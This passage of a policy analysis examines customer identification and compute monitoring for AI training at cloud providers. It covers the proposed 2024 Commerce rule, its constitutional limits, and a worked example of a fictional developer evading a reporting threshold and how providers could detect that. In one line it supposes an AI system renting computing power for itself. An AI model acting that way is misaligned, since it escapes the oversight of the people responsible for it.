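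Records of chip counts and hours look much more like deposit slips than a map of someone's movements. The provider creates them to bill the customer, which is usually a company and so, under *Shultz*, has a weaker claim to privacy than a person. But the provider has rights too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A law that let officials demand a provider's customer records on the spot would have the same defect.

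### Lu's argument about encrypted data

The harder cases involve what a customer stores and runs on the provider's machines. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that a law forcing providers to open encrypted data would probably violate both the Fourth Amendment and the First, which protects speech. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data, and they also sell confidential computing, which hides data from the provider even while chips process it. To inspect a customer's training data, a provider might therefore have to build a way around its own security.

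The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that searches customers' files for its own purposes, but it does apply if the company is acting as the government's agent. Lu looks for the dividing line in cases about technology companies that find images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller* (2020, not the 1976 case of the same name), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, because federal law required it to report such images but not to look for them. Lu reasons that a compute provider could likewise report a violation it already knew about without becoming an agent, but would probably become one if it began reading customers' training data because a new law required it. Banks routinely search their customers' transactions because the law requires it, but since the 1976 decision customers have had little constitutional ground to object.

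Lu's argument therefore depends on customers having a protected interest in their encrypted data. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts have long treated as a sign that the owner expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued instead in 2001 that encrypted text is more like text in a foreign language, which the government may translate if it can. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Lu's view seems stronger for cloud customers, because an appeals court held in 2010 that people keep their Fourth Amendment rights in the contents of their email even when the provider's terms allow it to look at them. Even with these rights, the government could still obtain customers' data, though it would usually need a warrant.

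Lu distinguishes facts from opinions in applying the First Amendment. Courts readily uphold laws that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable, so a duty to report that a customer used a certain amount of computing would pass. A duty to judge whether the customer's model could help with cyberattacks might face a stricter test, because the provider would be giving an opinion on a disputed question. But banks have been reporting their suspicions to the government for decades, which makes this objection weaker.

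Lu also argues that making a provider write software to defeat its own encryption would be compelled speech. Several courts have treated computer code as speech, but they distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. A decryption tool looks much more like the second kind. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI unlocked the phone another way, and the court never fully resolved the question.

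Even if all of Lu's objections are right, a government could still require most of the record keeping in the 2024 proposal. It could have providers keep and report customers' names, addresses and payment details, the chips they rented, the hours they used them and an estimate of total operations. Lu objects to orders to read training data, code or model weights that the customer has encrypted, and to any requirement to build a way to access them. It is less clear whether a government could require providers to identify the type of job from hardware signals. The signals do not reveal the customer's files, but a provider might have to install new monitoring to collect them, and Lu thinks a court could find that too burdensome.

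Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. So if software flags a training run as suspicious, a regulator would be safer getting a warrant before looking at more than the usage records.

### Fewer customers, but no definition of a suspicious one

A compute scheme would be easier to run because it would produce far fewer reports. FinCEN has to analyze more than 26 million reports a year on cash and suspicious activity from many kinds of businesses. An AI regulator would hear from a few large providers about customers it could list on a page or two, so it could read every report and call the provider with questions. It could also manage the errors. If software misclassified one large job in 20, as in the tests that Heim and colleagues cite, there would be about ten mistakes in 200 jobs a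 year.

Egan and Heim also propose that the government reassess the threshold periodically, in consultation with the industry, so that it does not become outdated as the $10,000 threshold has.

Banks have a clearer idea of what to look for than compute providers would. Money laundering is a legally defined crime, and FinCEN regularly tells banks what the latest schemes look like. In fiscal 2025 it issued a dozen alerts, notices and analyses on subjects including oil smuggling, fentanyl and Chinese laundering networks. A large training run, by contrast, is usually legal, and a dangerous one may look exactly like a harmless one from the outside. When the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies report certain foreign customers' training runs, it left open how to decide whether a model could be put to malicious use.

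Egan and Heim propose that the government draw up profiles of high-risk customers and require providers to report any customer that matches. The profiles would give providers a clear standard to apply, but they describe the customer, not the training run, so they would miss a respectable company doing something reckless. Providers could also report when a customer's use differs from what it declared, which would not require them to decide whether the model was dangerous.

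## The proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed bank-style customer checks for cloud companies. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require American providers of infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Almost three years later, there is no sign of a final version, and President Trump has revoked the executive order behind the AI provisions.

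### From rented servers to training runs

The rule began as a measure against hackers. Foreign attackers were renting American servers to steal data or spy, then moving to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not have known who their customers were. On January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers. In a letter to Congress quoted by LexBlog, he explained that attackers could switch servers and destroy the evidence before officials finished the legal process for obtaining records. Commerce asked for public comments that September and received 21, but did not propose a rule until 2024.

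In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested customer checks for a different purpose, which was to show the government who was building the most powerful AI models. The checks would apply to customers using at least as much computing as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of the time. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a developer working at that scale could easily afford the checks.

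A provider would convert the chip-hours on a customer's bill into operations and complete its checks before the customer crossed the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested that the provider obtain proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, and a general description of what the computing was for. It would also record the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of each of the customer's owners and key employees. It would then watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose, such as training by a customer that had said it was only running finished models.

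The government's profiles of high-risk customers might include warning signs such as unexplained funding, presence on a US sanctions list, large data transfers to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models typically use. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that a customer was a genuine legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent computing power for itself.

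On October 30, 2023, the same month that Egan and Heim published their proposal, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It directed Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who trained certain large models, and to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) tied the order to the same national emergency over foreign cyberattacks as Trump's order. That helps to explain why the resulting rule covers only foreign customers and defines a worrying model by its usefulness in cyberattacks. A provider would not have to report an American company that trained an identical model on the same chips.

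### Checking every foreign customer

Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. It would first have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners (defined much as in the banking rules) are "U.S. persons," a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States. If they all are, the rest of the rule wouldn't apply. In practice, the provider would collect information from every customer, because it can't know who is foreign without asking and would have to use reasonable diligence to check customers who claim to be U.S. persons.

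Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would obtain a name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. It would also log the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It could verify the customer's identity with documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The program would have to set out when the provider would refuse a customer, restrict an account during checks or close it if the checks failed. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

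Most of this information would stay with the provider until law enforcement asked for it, much as in the record-keeping role that Heim and colleagues describe. Commerce would mainly receive information about the provider. In an annual form, the provider would describe how it checks customers and detects cyberattacks and large training runs. It would also list its foreign resellers and state how many foreign accounts remained unverified and when it would close them. Commerce could require the provider to submit a copy of the program within ten days, assess how well the provider was following it and request an audit.

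The rule defines infrastructure as a service broadly enough to include free trials, small virtual servers and services that speed up or redirect internet traffic. A student in Brazil who rented one cheap server to host a website would have to go through the identity check. This breadth makes sense for catching hackers, who can do a lot of damage from a cheap server, but it does almost nothing to identify frontier developers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers learn much more about far fewer customers, without exempting American ones.

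Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity program if they had a good enough system for preventing abuse. The system would look for red flags, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them. The provider's board or a senior manager would have to approve the system. Commerce would also consider whether the provider shared data on threats through an industry consortium and voluntarily helped criminal investigators. An exempt provider would still have to report training runs.

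### Foreign resellers

Customers could avoid an identity check at an American provider by renting the same servers through a reseller abroad. The rule would therefore allow providers to deal only with foreign resellers that ran their own identification programs. The provider would collect information on each program and certify it to Commerce every year. If it received evidence that a reseller wasn't following its program, it would have to take steps to close the account. It would have 30 days to end the relationship once it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. American resellers would count as providers themselves, although they could adopt the program of the company whose services they sold.

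Commenters in 2021 argued that covering providers' foreign subsidiaries would go beyond Trump's order, and Commerce agreed that a foreign subsidiary is not a U.S. provider. A data center that a subsidiary owns and runs abroad therefore seems to fall outside the rule, unless the subsidiary is reselling its parent's services. A foreign developer could seek computing there to avoid being reported.

### Reporting a training run

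A provider would have 15 days to report to the Commerce Department a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report such a transaction to its American provider, which would then have to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction.

The duty would depend on what the provider knew. Commerce borrowed its definition of knowledge from the export rules, which include awareness that something is highly probable. Regulators can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores the facts, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by refusing to look at an obvious training run.

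The Bureau of Industry and Security gives several examples of reportable transactions. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own computing services. The company has to report this if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a model of this kind. In another, an American company agrees to train a model that doesn't initially meet the definition, and has to report it upon learning during training that the model will. If a company trains a model on machines in somebody else's building, the company has to report it, not the building's owner.

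Besides identifying the customer, the provider would have to report the estimated number of operations in the training run, the run's expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It could get most of this from its own records. It would also have to describe how the developer protected the model's weights and list any security incidents in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code. The provider would often have to rely on the customer for this security information, but it would still have to certify that the whole report was true and complete.

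The proposed text does not specify how much computing would make a model reportable. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and revise them as the technology changed, and said they might include a computing threshold. The underlying definition covers models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing serious security risks. Without a computing threshold, providers would have struggled to decide which customers to report, because they usually can't see a customer's data or measure what its model can do.

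A report to Commerce would not stop a training run, and the customer would not have to wait for approval. If the customer signed a contract well in advance, Commerce might learn of the run before it began and could ask for more information. Commerce could also recommend that the provider reduce the risk from a foreign customer's training, and a provider that ignored the recommendation could expect closer scrutiny.

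### Cutting off customers and countries

The rule's strongest enforcement powers, called "special measures," apply to cyberattacks. The secretary of commerce could prohibit or restrict accounts held by a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks, or of supplying them to attackers. The secretary could also restrict the accounts of everyone in a country where significant numbers of people did this. Neither measure would target a foreign developer that trained a dangerous model but had no connection to cyberattacks.

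Before acting against a country, the secretary would have to consider how many attacks came from it and whether it cooperated with American investigators. For a person or company, the secretary would consider how much of its business was legitimate and whether a milder measure would work. In both cases, the secretary would have to consult the heads of several other departments and weigh the harm to American providers. A restriction would last up to a year unless the secretary renewed it.

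These safeguards protect innocent customers, but they also delay enforcement. The secretary would have to publish the decision, and no provider would have to carry it out for at least 180 days. Trump's order responded to attackers who switch servers before investigators can reach them, and six months' public notice would give them time to do so. The power would therefore work better against an established reseller than against a hacker using a false name.

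Providers that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $50 million contract for a training run, the maximum would be $100 million. Tying the penalty to the size of the contract would make it harder for a provider to profit by protecting a large customer. Willful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

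### The cost estimate

Commerce put the total cost to American companies at between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because Commerce didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. For the low figure, it assumed there were 25 providers, 20 of which would need to set up a program. For the high figure, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although it acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud services.

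Even the high estimate may be too low for the largest providers. It assumes that each company opens 1,000 new accounts a year that need checking, while the low estimate assumes 100. Each check takes a manager about 20 minutes and costs $39. At that rate, a provider that opened a million new foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million on these checks, though automation would presumably make them cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking existing customers and any business lost to foreign competitors.

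Commerce could not estimate the benefits in dollars. It argued that cyberattacks are costly and that large parts of the economy depend on cloud services, but it had no figure for how many attacks the checks would prevent.

### Objections and replies

In the proposal, Commerce addressed comments it had received in 2021, before the rule included anything about AI. Most commenters who discussed the burden said the checks would be expensive and asked Commerce to weigh the cost against the benefit to national security. Commerce responded by letting providers design their own programs to suit their size and risks. It also offered exemptions and dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, because it decided that collecting them was unnecessary and too burdensome.

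Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled attackers know how to get around them. Commerce noted this objection but did not answer it directly. The objection is strong for small servers, which a hacker can rent with only a stolen identity and a payment card. A false identity would be harder to maintain during a months-long training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, especially if the provider investigated the customer as thoroughly as Egan and Heim proposed.

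Some commenters wanted to be sure that providers could obey the rule without violating the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or California's consumer privacy law. Others worried that the rule would disrupt international negotiations over data transfers. Commerce replied that it had tried to make the rule consistent with these obligations, reasoning that the information was either unprotected or fell under an exemption, but it did not say which exemptions it meant.

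This reply leaves providers with a difficulty in Europe. The GDPR protects an individual's name, home address and internet address. Companies may process such data to meet a legal obligation, but that obligation must come from EU or member-country law, so an American rule would not qualify. A provider would need another justification, such as a legitimate interest in keeping criminals off its servers, and would have to defend it for huge numbers of ordinary customers. Egan and Heim's scheme would raise the same issue for the owners and staff of a few companies.

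Other commenters thought European privacy law already protected too much. They wanted the rule to help investigators find out who registered a domain name, which has become harder since the GDPR took effect. The rule would not have done this, because Commerce's definition of cloud services excludes domain registration.

Commenters also warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers based in other countries. Commerce said it had modeled the procedure partly on the Treasury's sanctions process and tried to keep costs down. The requirement to consider competitive harm before imposing a measure partly addresses the concern about losing customers, but a customer might leave before the government acted.

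In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* (2024), Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks despite their limitations, but wanted Commerce to hold back the AI reporting requirement until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Matching rules would make it harder for a developer to escape reporting by renting in another country, but waiting for them would let other governments delay the American rule. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) with the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American cloud services, but argued that the proposed methods would be ineffective.

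### What remains of the rule

In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on AI training and the new duties for foreign resellers. The identity checks on providers' own customers and the special measures came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump himself had signed. That order appears to remain in force. The White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) still cited it on January 16, 2025, days before Biden left office.

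Commerce seems to have left the proposal pending. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, listed it as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists nothing after April 29, 2024, when the comment period closed and the government began processing the comments. If Commerce finalized only the parts based on Trump's order, providers would have to identify their foreign customers but not report what those customers trained.

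In November 2026, Commerce turned to chip licenses to control some customers' remote access to computing power. Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The researcher Ansari was still assessing identity checks in 2026, but as a way to govern AI computing. That is closer to Egan and Heim's purpose than to the original aim of catching hackers.

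## A worked check of an unreported training run

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above 10^26 operations, and requires compute providers to check that developers have done so. A fictional developer, Pellworth, rents 40,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip from 2023, for 90 days. It tells its provider that half the chips will train a new model, the other half will run its existing models for the public, and no training run will exceed 10^26 operations. In fact, it trains a single model on all 40,000 chips without notifying the government.

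### Identity and declaration

A provider would have to prepare before a customer like Pellworth arrived. In the process that Heim and colleagues outline, the provider first lists the types of cluster it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be only a few. It then records how known jobs behave on each type and uses the recordings to set limits, or to train software that recognizes large training runs. Providers with similar hardware could pool their recordings. An order for any listed cluster triggers the checks, so the provider starts looking into Pellworth before it gives it access to the chips.

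The provider already has much of the information it needs to verify who Pellworth is. Providers typically collect legal names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and IP addresses, and even the time zone and language of a user's device. A customer can fake much of this. But 40,000 chips for 90 days comes to 86.4 million chip-hours, or about $173 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so the provider can afford to investigate the company's owners. In June 2026, American cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), which describes the providers' knowledge of their largest customers as "informal awareness."

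The provider also uses the identity check to work out which accounts to add together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises verifiers to assume that a cloud provider's many customers might all be working for one actor. If a sister company of Pellworth rented another 10,000 chips under a different name, the provider would need to count those too.

Next, Pellworth declares what it plans to do. A useful declaration states how many chips each job will use and for how long, how many parameters (weights) the model has, and how many tokens of text it will learn from. A declaration of "AI research" would be useless because no evidence could contradict it. The provider can estimate the number of operations from the parameters and tokens, using the rule of thumb that training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token.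 *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the same rule.

Pellworth declares a model with 350 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens. Six times 350 billion times 25 trillion is about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, which is roughly half the threshold and matches what 20,000 chips could do in 90 days. Pellworth is really training a model with 500 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens, which takes 1.05 × 10^26 operations. Pellworth can do the same calculations as its provider and make the false declaration consistent, so the provider has to compare it with evidence Pellworth did not write.

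### Counting the operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. The simplest method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and by the time the customer has them. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

40,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

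That is a ceiling, because real training runs never keep every chip at full speed. The share of the peak that the chips reach is called utilization. Heim and colleagues assume 34%, which gives:

3.1 × 10^26 × 0.34 ≈ 1.05 × 10^26

The provider can work out the ceiling from the order form on the first day. It is mainly useful for ruling customers out. A customer with fewer than about 13,000 H100s for 90 days could not reach 10^26 operations even at full speed, so the provider can ignore them unless they are part of a larger training run. Pellworth could reach 10^26 operations three times over.

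The second figure is much less certain. Pellworth crosses the threshold only if its utilization is above 32.5%. At 30% it would use 0.92 × 10^26 operations and would not have to report the run, so a provider that guessed 34% would wrongly accuse it. The ceiling also depends on the number format. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, which would double the ceiling, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that at least one company has trained a large language model with 8-bit numbers.

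Heim and colleagues get this calculation wrong. They write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 operations. With each chip rated at 989 trillion operations a second, 60,000 chips would perform almost 1.6 × 10^26 operations under those conditions, and about 38,000 would be enough. A provider that used 60,000 chips as its cutoff would not have checked Pellworth.

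Measuring utilization is better than assuming it. Accelerators have built-in counters that record the instructions they execute, and a provider can also measure how much data moves in and out of a chip's memory. Power consumption is a rougher guide, since it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even an exact count of operations only sets an upper limit on the compute used for the training run, because some of the operations may have been for other work.

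Timing is another problem. At 34% utilization, Pellworth passes 10^26 operations after 86 of its 90 days, so a provider that waited until then would have only four days left to act. Egan and Heim's customer-check scheme has the provider set warnings at fractions of the threshold, as Ansari describes. A warning at half the threshold would come after 43 days.

### Telling training from inference

The provider calculates that Pellworth's whole cluster will perform about 1.05 × 10^26 operations. If half the chips really are serving the public, the training run accounts for only half of that and is legal. The provider therefore has to find out what the second 20,000 chips are doing, a step called workload classification.

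In a large training run, chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular patterns. Internet traffic is an even simpler clue, since an engineer glancing at a dashboard would find it odd for an inference service on 20,000 chips to have hardly any.

Software can learn to spot less obvious differences. The early benchmark, the 2022 MIT Supercloud Dataset, contains technical readings from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI accelerators. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on it distinguished AI jobs across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, but they doubt the result would carry over to a working data center. Researchers ran most of the jobs, so the software and datasets were more uniform than real customers' would be, and the experiments covered few types and sizes of hardware.

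Rahman and Tajdari provided much better evidence in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the data-center B200. Once a second, they recorded nine basic readings that the chips already supply, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these exposes a customer's code or data. From 30 seconds of readings, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Accuracy was above 99% when they tested the software on a type of chip they had left out when training it.

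Customers can disguise training as other work, but this makes the training less efficient. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of their training jobs in 20 ways and tested the software on each kind of disguise after training it on the others. Average accuracy was 92%, although it fell as low as 43% when the evader had studied how the software worked. The software caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that ran on several chips at once. That is encouraging for checks on large runs, but those jobs used at most eight chips, and Pellworth has 40,000.

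Rahman and Tajdari's method relies on readings from the chip, which whoever controls the machine could falsify. A cloud customer usually doesn't control that part of the machine. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tests a method for cases where nobody trusts the operator. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. Disguising training as inference cut its speed by 28% to 69%, depending on the model and the method. At those rates, Pellworth's 90-day run would take about 125 to 290 days.

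*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) starts from the customer's declaration, as Pellworth's provider does. Kimpson recorded the current that an H200 drew while idle and while running inference, then had software flag anything that departed from the recording. The software needs no examples of training. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. However, the check depends on an accurate recording. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the recording, the software raised alarms almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so a verifier would soon notice the mistake. A corrupted recording is more dangerous, because if the operator secretly runs training while the verifier is recording, the software can later miss hidden training without any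 sign that it has stopped working.

At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the 20,000 chips that Pellworth claims to use for inference would set off about 55,000 false alarms a day. A provider would have to judge chips in groups instead of one by one, and Kimpson's single-chip experiment did not test that.

Metering the whole building's power avoids having to monitor every chip. The chips in a large run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power demand rises and falls at the same rate. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tracked this rhythm as it sped up and slowed down. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, using only two meter readings a second. But they tested it on simulated power data, and other machinery with a similar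 rhythm would also trigger it.

In April, Ansari found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. There are now several, though they come from single chips and a simulation. Also, none of the three experiments on real chips lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs, and a cluster doing reinforcement learning spends much of its time on inference.

### Why most flags could be wrong

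Even a classifier with 95% accuracy could easily be wrong about most of the jobs it flags, because reportable training runs are rare.

Suppose providers run 1,000 large jobs in a year, of which ten are reportable training runs, and the classifier makes mistakes 5% of the time in each direction:

| | Reportable runs | Other jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |
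| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

About 50 of the 59 flags are false, even though the classifier is usually right about individual cases, because compliant cases outnumber violations 99 to 1.

Even with Rahman and Tajdari's lower error rates, the software would flag all or nearly all of the ten reportable runs and about 30 other jobs, so three in four flags would still be false. In their own tests, more than 97% of the flags were correct, but 62% of the jobs they ran were training, a higher share than a provider will see among its customers' jobs.

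The easiest remedy is to count operations first. If the provider can use chip numbers and hours alone to rule out 900 of the 1,000 jobs as too small to matter, the 95% classifier examines only the remaining 100. It flags 9.5 reportable runs and 4.5 others, so about two-thirds of its flags are right. Watching for longer, up to the full 90 days of a 90-day job, may also help. That would smooth out random errors, but an unusual job that looks like training for 30 seconds may keep looking like it until the job ends.

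A provider can also adjust how readily the software flags a run. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator searching for secret training would want to catch every run and accept more false alarms, while a provider would prefer not to bother paying customers. If the provider chooses the setting, the regulator should expect a lenient one. Whatever the setting, a flag with these odds is a reason to question the customer but is much too weak to support an accusation.

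### Questions and a referral

Pellworth's provider finds that the workload on the second group of 20,000 chips looks like training, and asks why. Pellworth replies that fewer people used its service than it had hoped, so it used the spare chips to train a second model. It says that each model needs about 5.2 × 10^25 operations and that neither requires notice.

This story is believable, and telling training from inference can't disprove it, but the traffic between the two groups of chips can. When two groups train copies of one model on different data, they have to exchange their updates to the model, usually after every step. Each exchange is about as large as the model, as Seferis and Fist explain. For a model with 500 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, that is about a terabyte. Groups training two separate models have no reason to exchange such updates. Providers already measure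 this traffic to keep their networks running, and Heim and colleagues list it as a sign that chips are working on the same job, even when nobody can tell what the job is.

The provider finds a large, regular exchange between the two groups. It asks Pellworth for proof that it notified the government, and Pellworth has none.

An honest developer could produce some of the same signals. In reinforcement learning, one group of chips might generate answers while another trained on them, and the two would exchange data constantly. Pellworth's first description of its cluster, half training and half inference, would then be almost true. A provider can't settle whether the operations used to generate the answers count toward the threshold, because that is a legal question.

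The provider therefore refers the case to the regulator. It can supply the customer's identity, the number of chips, the dates, a summary of the traffic and both of Pellworth's explanations. Unless it has measured utilization directly, it should give its estimate of the operations as a range, such as 0.9 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26 for utilization between 30% and 40%. The referral contains no code, training data or model weights, but it shows that Pellworth's account doesn't fit the evidence. The regulator can then demand Pellworth's training logs to establish how large the run was.

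Questioning a customer alerts it to the provider's suspicions. Pellworth learned of them at the first question and had time to move its model elsewhere. Banks avoid this problem because they may not tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report. But many of a compute provider's flags are false, and reporting every one without asking would overwhelm the regulator with reports about innocent customers. A law would have to specify when a provider should stop asking and report.

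### The same run at two providers

Suppose that Pellworth rents 20,000 chips from each of two providers and truthfully tells both that it is using them for training. Each provider counts about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, which matches the declaration and falls well short of the threshold. The run goes unreported even though both providers have done their jobs properly. Pellworth could also rent all 40,000 chips from one provider for 45 days, then move the half-trained model to the other and continue. Each provider would count the same number of operations as before.

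Splitting the run in either of these ways is structuring, and it works because the providers look only at totals. A customer's rate of computing use is harder to hide. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit on operations per second low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three years. They reason that the frontier would have advanced by then, and they assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months.

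Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives about 10^18 per second, the output of roughly 3,100 H100s at 34% utilization. Pellworth uses 20,000 chips at each of its two providers, about six times this limit. To stay under the limit and still finish in 90 days, it would need 13 providers, but Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten can host frontier training.

A high rate shows only that a customer might be doing part of something larger, so somebody has to combine the records to find out. Under Seferis and Fist's method, providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using a customer identifier in place of a name. They start recording jobs as possible training at around 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the legal threshold, because a run might be split into many pieces. Each half of Pellworth's run passes that mark in less than two days. The method then adds up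 jobs that follow one another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. Pellworth's two halves, at about 5.2 × 10^25 operations each, total 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the legal threshold.

Splitting the run across providers simultaneously also leaves a clue at each one. A training job normally exchanges little data with outside networks, so one that sends huge amounts of data to another company's data center at regular intervals stands out. Moving the model once, halfway through training, is much less conspicuous, and shared records are then the best chance of catching it. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring use below the threshold for the same reason.

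Seferis and Fist rely on reasoning and have not tested the method on real customers. They say it would fail if developers learned to train a frontier model in parts that hardly needed to communicate. Experiments they cite had cut the traffic about 500-fold, but only on models with a billion parameters or fewer. They argue that even a thousandth of the usual traffic for a frontier model would be large enough to notice.

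False alarms are a more immediate weakness. The method treats a job as possible training if its total operations, its rate of operations or the speed of its internal network is high. A popular chatbot would meet the first two criteria, and so would almost any customer with more than 3,100 H100s. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because few companies can afford computing on this scale. But the number of customers to inspect will grow as AI services do, and most will be innocent. The method also depends on the identity check. If Pellworth rented from the two providers through two companies with no visible connection, the central body would have no reason to combine their totals.

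### Proving facts without opening the files

The provider has so far learned the size and type of Pellworth's job without looking inside it. That is not enough to check what data Pellworth used, or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

A trusted execution environment might supply the missing evidence without exposing Pellworth's files. This protected hardware mode hides a running program from the machine's operator and produces a signed statement about what ran. The H100 already has one, as do data-center processors from AMD and Intel. A regulator could approve a test program, and Pellworth could run it on its model in the protected mode. The provider would receive a signed result without seeing the model. A similar program might confirm that a banned dataset was not used in training.

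Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in production, and that checking training was less explored than checking a finished model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues still found unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges in relying on the chips' own features in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and warned that some insecure chips might need replacing. Their standard is higher than a provider's because they want checks that hold up against a government determined to cheat.

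Baker and colleagues also distinguish between proving that a declared job ran as described and proving that there were no undeclared jobs. Pellworth could supply valid signed proof about 20,000 of its chips and disclose nothing about the rest. One solution they describe is to check the declared jobs by rerunning parts of them on secure chips, then compare the computing those jobs should have used with the total implied by power meters or other sensors. If the total is much larger, the difference needs to be explained.

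*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data center. The devices would compute a hash of the traffic, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector would hold only the hashes, which don't reveal the contents. If a dispute arose later, the operator would have to send the original data to a secure facility, where the inspector could confirm that it matched. Checking 3,200 hashes at random would give a 96% chance of catching an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

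This would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop anyone from training one. The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave the later steps, such as rerunning AI jobs exactly enough to compare the results, to other researchers.

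Other proposals would change what chips report. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with secure, built-in meters for counting operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements that might work even when a regulator trusts neither the chip's built-in software nor the machine it sits in. Most of this would be unnecessary when a customer rents from an independent provider, because the provider can read its own meters.

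### Which duties a provider can check

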